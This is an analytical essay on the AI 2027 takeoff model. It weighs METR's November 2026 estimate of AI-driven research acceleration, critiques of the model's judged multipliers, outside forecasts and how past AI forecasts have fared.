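This also lowers Cotra's estimate. Making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast would take a labour uplift of only 2 to 3, instead of 4 to 9, before allowing for harder problems. With METR's central figures, the uplift K is about 2.4. If the company had kept research compute on its old path, that uplift would have made software progress only 1.6 times as fast.

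METR's confidence about training compute doesn't answer Tadepalli, because a company can expand its experiments without making its largest training runs grow any faster. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could therefore have afforded far more research compute, but that total includes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three public measures of AI development. A few years of that data would show whether research compute grew in step with AI's help.

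Tadepalli assumes that each additional chip costs the same. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, says Tadepalli concedes this is likely false, since a company may have to take chips from training or customers. If labour rose by a factor of K and research compute by only K^0.3, AI would deserve about 80% of the credit it shares with compute, or 64% of the whole acceleration. His conclusion that AI's share is below half therefore holds only if Anthropic quickly moved a lot of compute into research.

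How much progress is "due to AI" also depends on whether indirect effects count. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test, AI indirectly caused the extra progress from those chips. Including that progress is reasonable when forecasting a company that can keep buying chips. But the AI 2027 takeoff model holds compute fixed, so its progress multiplier should include only AI's direct effect.

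### The pace in the scenario

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI-driven pace of 1.7 is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Checking this requires converting the scenario's software multipliers into overall acceleration.

The takeoff model assigns a multiplier to each milestone and interpolates for the months in between. Because the multiplier rises exponentially with the work done, its inverse falls by the same amount each month until the next milestone. The table applies this rule to the scenario's dates. The last column assumes that software supplies half of normal progress and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate.

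| Month in 2027 | Milestone | Progress multiplier | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | SC | 5 | 3 |
| April | | 6 | 3.5 |
| May | | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| June | | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| July | | 14 | 7.4 |
| August | SAR | 25 | 13 |
| September | | 36 | 18 |
| October | | 63 | 32 |
| November | SIAR | 250 | 126 |
| December | ASI | 2,000 | 1,000 |

An overall acceleration of 1.7 corresponds to a software speedup of 2.4, less than half the scenario's multiplier for March 2027. By this conversion, the scenario must pass an overall acceleration of 1.7 before March. METR's estimate is for October 2026, so actual progress would be less than five months ahead of the scenario.

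The claim could still be right, because the two figures have different baselines. METR compares Anthropic's pace with its past pace, while the scenario's multiplier compares AI-assisted researchers with unaided ones on the same problems, which by March 2027 are harder than they would have been without AI. If a year of normal software progress makes research 2.9 times as hard, a company whose software was eight months ahead of its old schedule would face problems about twice as hard. With a multiplier of 5, its software would then improve about 2.4 times as fast as in the past, for an overall acceleration of 1.7. A lead of five months is therefore plausible, but it depends on how hard the scenario company's remaining problems are.

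The comparison also covers only speed. The scenario's company has an SC in March. METR reports that Anthropic's AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about both the pace and AI's share of it, substantial acceleration came before full automation of coding, which would suggest that the forecast's multiplier for the SC is not too high. If hiring, new training methods or extra research compute contributed more to the speedup than METR thinks, the comparison provides little evidence about that multiplier.

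### The November 2026 forecast

METR's report was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of an SAR before 2029 at 50%. By 10 November all the update's authors thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that companies don't deliberately slow down by much.

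| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate how much of Anthropic's research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much each extra point on the capabilities index adds to AI's software speedup | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if a software explosion occurs | Some time in 2027 |
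| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first method assumes that AI's taste keeps improving at its recent rate. In the AI Futures Model, taste improves with each doubling of effective compute, so more frequent doublings move AI through the range of human researchers faster. This method gives July 2027 or September 2027, depending on whether it accounts for uncertainty in the parameters. It leaves out further acceleration from automation, which would make the date earlier.

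Extrapolating labour uplift gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues fit an exponential curve to staff reports and find when uplift would be high enough for an SAR. They think the curve may rise too slowly, since it also leaves out the effect of automation, but they think the reports may be exaggerated.

The third method extrapolates from Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does at different levels of independence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Benjamin Todd's version, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and the research is close to fully automated by the end of the year. This forecast assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

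The model-based method starts from thousands of possible futures and discards those that don't match METR's estimate. It gives an earlier date than the taste extrapolation because it allows automation to speed up progress further, and because AI usually already has better taste in the futures that remain. In the median case, AI's taste matches the median company researcher's in September 2026. If the best researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, as the model assumes, AI has to close that gap in about five months. At Jaffe and Sherburn's doubling time of roughly three months, this would take just under six months, but that doubling time comes from tasks where someone else had already chosen the problem.

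Filtering relies heavily on one measurement. Even with Kokotajlo's August parameters, fewer than 4% of runs had reached a pace of 1.7 by November. Suppose METR would report a number this high 60% of the time if AI were speeding up progress that much, and 10% of the time if it weren't. Starting from the model's 4%, the probability of such a speedup would then rise to only 20%. A reader who thinks the model was badly wrong has reason to choose a higher probability, but also has less reason to trust the runs that pass the filter.

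The forecast moves later if runs must also match an AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May 2026. A typical run that matches only the November figure of 1.7 is still below 1.2 in May and then climbs more steeply, so the runs that match both figures have slower growth.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss in the model's parameters and structure, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reach no strong conclusion. One of their main candidate explanations concerns coding by AIs that are close to the Automated Coder. They also find that each extra point on the capabilities index must recently have multiplied AI's software speedup by more than earlier points did. This could happen if a few unfinished tasks hold up all the rest. In the AI Futures Model, the ceiling on coding labour rises ever more steeply as automation nears completion, so a modest improvement in AI near the end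 can produce a large gain.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. But if nobody slows down, he would be surprised if AI had not come close to an SAR by the end of 2028. He also thinks that people who changed their forecasts sharply after METR's report should have done so earlier. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

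### Whether the acceleration will compound

Cotra points out that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, meaning that faster progress produces AI that speeds up progress further. METR's main analysis compares the average slope before October 2025 with the average slope afterwards, so it can detect a faster pace but not the continuing rise that compounding would produce.

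A rise in the AI-driven pace from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November would be a sign of compounding. AI's addition to the historical pace would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. If it kept doubling that fast, overall acceleration would reach 13, the scenario's level for an SAR, around the end of 2027. But if the pace had already been 1.4 in May, the addition would have doubled only every seven and a half months, and at that rate overall acceleration would reach 13 in mid-2029. METR's uncertainty about the pace on a single date is larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1.4.

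A lasting speedup is also compatible with a slow takeoff. Even if AI doubles the pace of progress, each further doubling of ability will take longer than the last on fixed hardware if the returns to research effort are below 1. If the returns are above 1, each doubling will be quicker. Distinguishing between these cases requires measuring both the company's current pace of progress and how quickly its problems are getting harder.

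Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This makes an early SAR more likely, but it is weaker evidence about what would follow. In the takeoff model, the multiplier rises from 25 to 2,000 mainly because AI becomes much better than any person at choosing experiments. Most of the speedup METR describes comes from AI helping people carry out research, which is possible even if AI never becomes that good at choosing experiments.

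## Why critics call this the scenario's weakest part

AI 2027's account of 2025 and 2026 mostly extends trends that anyone can check, such as benchmark scores, revenue and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Once AI automates coding, there is no past trend to extend. The takeoff model relies on about ten numbers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland chose nearly all of them by judgment. The model multiplies these estimates, which compounds their errors, and the later ones describe AI that nobody has observed.

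The takeoff model can fairly be called the scenario's weakest part only in comparison with the other numerical forecasts. On AXRP, Lifland says that one of the hardest parts of the scenario is predicting whether AI will share its developers' goals. He and his co-authors had no comparable model for that.

### What the critics object to

Newman's criticism bears most directly on takeoff. In Second Thoughts, he identifies four assumptions behind the forecast. AI must greatly speed up its own development, become good at a wide range of tasks, learn nearly all of this inside the lab, and reach the starting point without much help from earlier AI. He adds a fifth, that nothing unexpected gets in the way, and cites Hofstadter's law, a joke that things always take longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo pointed out that this restates the planning fallacy, people's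 tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

Newman also borrows Google engineer Jeff Dean's rule that engineers generally have to redesign a distributed computer system each time it grows 100-fold, because problems that didn't matter before become serious. A research process running 2,500 times as fast would probably encounter many such problems.

If each of Newman's five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would hold only 33% of the time. But the takeoff model doesn't assume everything goes right in every run, and one run in ten lasts past 2100. His argument works better as a criticism of how the model allows for surprises. Because the multipliers are fixed, a takeoff can be slow only if humans alone would need a very long time to do the research. The model leaves out the possibility that AI helps less than expected.

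The physicist titotal criticised the companion forecast, not the takeoff model. Lifland says on AXRP that he accepted some of titotal's specific points and changed the companion model, but disagrees with nearly all of the arguments against the value of such modelling. Those arguments would apply with more force to the takeoff model, because the companion forecast at least had METR's measurements to compare its curves with.

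### Errors that multiply

The SIAR's multiplier is the product of five rough estimates, so their errors compound. The estimates are 7 for faster researchers, 3 for more of them, 2.5 for better ones, 0.5 for the loss of diversity and 10 for superhuman research taste. Suppose each could easily be 1.5 times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.5. The true multiplier would then probably be between 100 and 620. If all five estimates are 1.5 times too high, the product is off by a factor of 7.6, and the true multiplier is 33.

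Errors are more likely to be independent when different people estimate separately. Kokotajlo and Lifland divided the parameters between them and didn't have time for both to estimate each one, though both found the overall results plausible. On AXRP, Lifland says some of the human-only times came from Kokotajlo's ideas, which he then extended to later milestones. A misjudgment about the first milestone could therefore affect the estimates for all the later ones.

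Researchers who study expert judgment have developed methods for reducing such errors. In a typical structured elicitation, several experts estimate each quantity separately, giving ranges as well as best guesses. They then compare reasons and revise their answers. In some methods, the organisers also test the experts on questions with known answers, and give more weight to those whose 80% ranges contain the true answer about 80% of the time.

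Kokotajlo and Lifland followed parts of this practice. They gave ranges for most inputs, published their reasoning and wrote down their own guess before seeing the results of their survey of company researchers. But they didn't use test questions with known answers, and the survey's eight respondents were their friends. Test questions would have been of limited help, because doing well on them is evidence of skill at similar questions, and there are no past takeoffs to base similar questions on.

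The questions were also unusually hard for experts to answer. To estimate the human-only times, they had to judge how long people would take to improve a superhuman AI on fixed hardware without the AI's help, which no researcher has experience of doing. Estimating how much slower work would go with a tenth of the compute is easier because researchers can draw on experience.

### Where judgment overrode the calculations

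Kokotajlo and Lifland often calculated a number or took one from a survey, then used a different one.

| Quantity | Calculation or survey | Number used |
|---|---|---|
| Research speed with a tenth of the compute | 60% | 40% |
| SC's multiplier | 5.8 | 5 |
| SAR's multiplier, by the first method | 417 | 25 |
| Jumps from the SIAR to superintelligence | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Rise in the multiplier from the SIAR to superintelligence | 18-fold | 8-fold |

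All five changes make takeoff slower, which is evidence against the suspicion that AI 2027 pushed its numbers upwards to fit a dramatic story. But the changes also mean that the calculations did little to constrain the result, because if a forecaster replaces a calculated number whenever it feels wrong, the final number mostly reflects the forecaster's intuition.

### The outside forecasters

The FutureSearch forecasters provided the only outside check on the lengths of the gaps. In the next table, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the forecasters' ranges appear to as well.

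| Gap | Kokotajlo and Lifland (years) | FutureSearch (years) | Number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) | 0.55 (0 to 2.1) | 4 |
| SAR to SIAR | 0.3 (0.04 to about 5.6) | 1 (0.1 to 2.1) | 3 |
| SIAR to superintelligence | 0.16 (0.01 to over 100) | No forecast | 0 |

The forecasters expected the first gap to take nearly twice as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, and the second more than three times as long. Adding the forecasters' medians for those two gaps to Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the last gives a takeoff of about 1.7 years, compared with 0.76 years using Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians alone. That is a little over twice as long, though still fast by most standards.

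The forecasters expected slower progress than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but saw less risk of a long stall in the second gap. Their range for that gap stops at about two years, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's extends beyond five. The forecasters also assumed that an SAR arrives in 2027, which favours a shorter estimate.

Three or four forecasters can't settle the matter, and they had no more experience of takeoff than AI 2027's authors did. Their forecasts mainly show that the medians depend on who makes the estimates. No one outside the team checked the estimate for the last gap, where the uncertainty is by far the largest.

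### The authors' defence

In their December 2025 disclaimer, Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their reliance on judgment as necessary because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively". Lifland also says on AXRP that forecasting AI timelines will unavoidably rely on intuition until more people agree on which trend to extrapolate and what its levels mean.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue for using judgment on the grounds that economic models fitted to past data can miss a change in what AI is able to do. They are wary of relying too heavily on such models and see thinking about specific levels of ability as a complement to them. The alternatives need judgment too. Forethought, for example, starts from measured returns to research effort and then adjusts them several times by factors that nobody has measured.

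Explicit guesses are also easier to criticise than a general impression that takeoff will be fast or slow. Lifland told AXRP he wished more people would pick the parameter they think is most wrong in the newer model and explain why. He was also unsure of his own two-year median from the AC to superintelligence, and put his 80th percentile at ten years or perhaps a bit more.

This is a good defence of using judgment, since anyone who has to plan for takeoff needs some estimate of its speed. But it doesn't justify treating the multipliers as certain. Doing so is a more serious fault than guessing, because it makes the published range of dates narrower than the authors' stated uncertainty implies.

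### How forecasts of AI have fared

The scenario's predictions for 2025 were somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised that estimate to about 75%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with the 85% the scenario predicted. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

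Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than occurring in 2027. When they allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, it moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both estimates assume that takeoff would slow by the same factor as benchmark scores and revenue, which nobody can check yet.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes a similar disappointment. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought METR's time horizon to eight hours by August. Instead, the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, which was faster than the historical average of about 210 days but far short of the jump he had thought possible.

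Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

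By that standard, AI 2027 did well. A pace of 65% to 75% means that events took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as predicted. For company leaders' predictions, Todd found a range of one to three times, so AI 2027 is towards the better end. Todd's results also weaken Newman's presumption that surprises cause delays, because recent surprises in AI have mostly been things that happened sooner than expected. Planners tend to be too optimistic about their own projects, but most people forecasting AI are watching other people's projects.

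These scores measure how well people predicted the next year or two of AI progress while humans were still directing the research, so none of them is direct evidence about takeoff. But superforecasters scored poorly, which suggests that a general talent for forecasting isn't enough here. That is a reason for caution about both FutureSearch's estimates and AI 2027's.

### The surprise of November 2026

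In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their forecasts had shortened only slightly and that better modelling and evidence had left them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR's assessment implied an AI-driven pace of 1.7, well above Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3. Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given that pace less than a 4% chance.

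The occurrence of one event given a 4% probability doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since one in 25 such events should happen. The 4% was also the model's output, and Kokotajlo's overall estimate might have been higher. More importantly, the result used to score the forecasts is itself a judgment. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

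The size of the error depends on how fast Anthropic was actually progressing and how much of the gain was due to AI. The next table compares METR's guess of 80% with the 44% that Tadepalli calculates after attributing part of the gain to research compute.

| Overall pace compared with the past | Pace due to AI, if its share is 80% | Pace due to AI, if its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Anthropic's own models) | 1.72 | 1.40 |
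| 1.4 (including other developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.18 |

Only the lowest of these figures falls within Greenblatt's range, though 1.32 is just outside it. His forecast was also closer if he meant the average for the year. If the AI-driven pace was 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, and AI's contribution grew exponentially, the average for 2026 would be about 1.35. Both forecasts were probably too low, but the evidence that they were slightly low is nearly as good as the evidence that they were far too low.

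Estimates of AI's effect at a given moment varied almost as much as the forecasts. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speedup in engineering at 1.6 and the speedup in overall AI progress at only about 1.15. Those figures were for existing AI, whose effects could be observed, so estimates of an SIAR's effect on research can hardly be more reliable.

### What the misses suggest about judged parameters

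Within a year, the AI Futures Project went from overestimating to underestimating how much AI speeds up software research, the quantity that matters most for takeoff. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario, they found that the speedup was smaller than predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI had helped in early 2025. The AI Futures Project had already lowered the speedup in its newer model for the period before AI fully automates coding, which helped push the forecast date of full automation back by three to five years. METR's assessment then suggested that the speedup in this period was larger than almost any run of the newer model allowed.

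The older forecast neglected the growing difficulty of research, and part of that change corrected this mistake. The correction moved the model further from the later estimate, even though fixing a mistake should improve a forecast. The most likely explanation is that some parameters set by judgment were too low and the mistake had been compensating for them.

Newman's argument would suggest a uniformly slower takeoff forecast, while METR's result might suggest a uniformly faster one. Neither shift would fix the forecast, so it is better to widen the range in both directions, giving more weight both to takeoffs of a few months and to takeoffs of several years.

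Another comparison from November points the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam compares the AI 2027 scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time are 111 times as long in the scenario as at OpenAI, and 114 times as long as at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are also too high, by factors of 33 and 41. Naam had already presented a sceptic's view of self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

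Some of this gap has innocent explanations. METR's test tasks are tidier than real research tasks, and the curve AI 2027 originally displayed contained an error. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, time horizons in early 2026 were growing at two thirds of the pace on that curve but were in line with a typical run of the actual model.

If Naam and METR are both right, AI was speeding up research a lot even though it could finish only fairly short research tasks by itself. The forecasters would have overestimated how independently AI could work and underestimated how much it would help at a given level of independence. This would support a multiplier of 5 or more for the SC, but also mean the SC was further away.

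### What remains untested

The AI 2027 takeoff model starts with the superhuman coder (SC), so it made no prediction for November 2026. That month's surprise tested the model's successor and the people who chose the parameters for both models. It provides some indirect evidence about the SC's multiplier, but almost none about the other three multipliers or any of the human-only times.

The miss may affect those later numbers, depending on its cause, which is still unknown. Suppose the forecasters underestimated how much extra labour can achieve with limited compute. Raising the weight on labour from 0.6 to 0.7 would mean that researchers who work 30 times as fast produce a speedup of about 11 instead of 7. If the SAR's multiplier and the later ones rose in proportion, the formula would give a takeoff of under eight months instead of ten. If AI instead became capable sooner than expected,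 the SC's date would move but the length of takeoff need not change. And if hiring or extra chips caused much of the acceleration, neither the date nor the length would have to change much.

Direct evidence about the later multipliers can come only from AI that has reached the later milestones. METR's team spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic. In the takeoff model, an assessment that long would take up most of the median time between the SAR and the SIAR, and it would last longer than the last gap between milestones.
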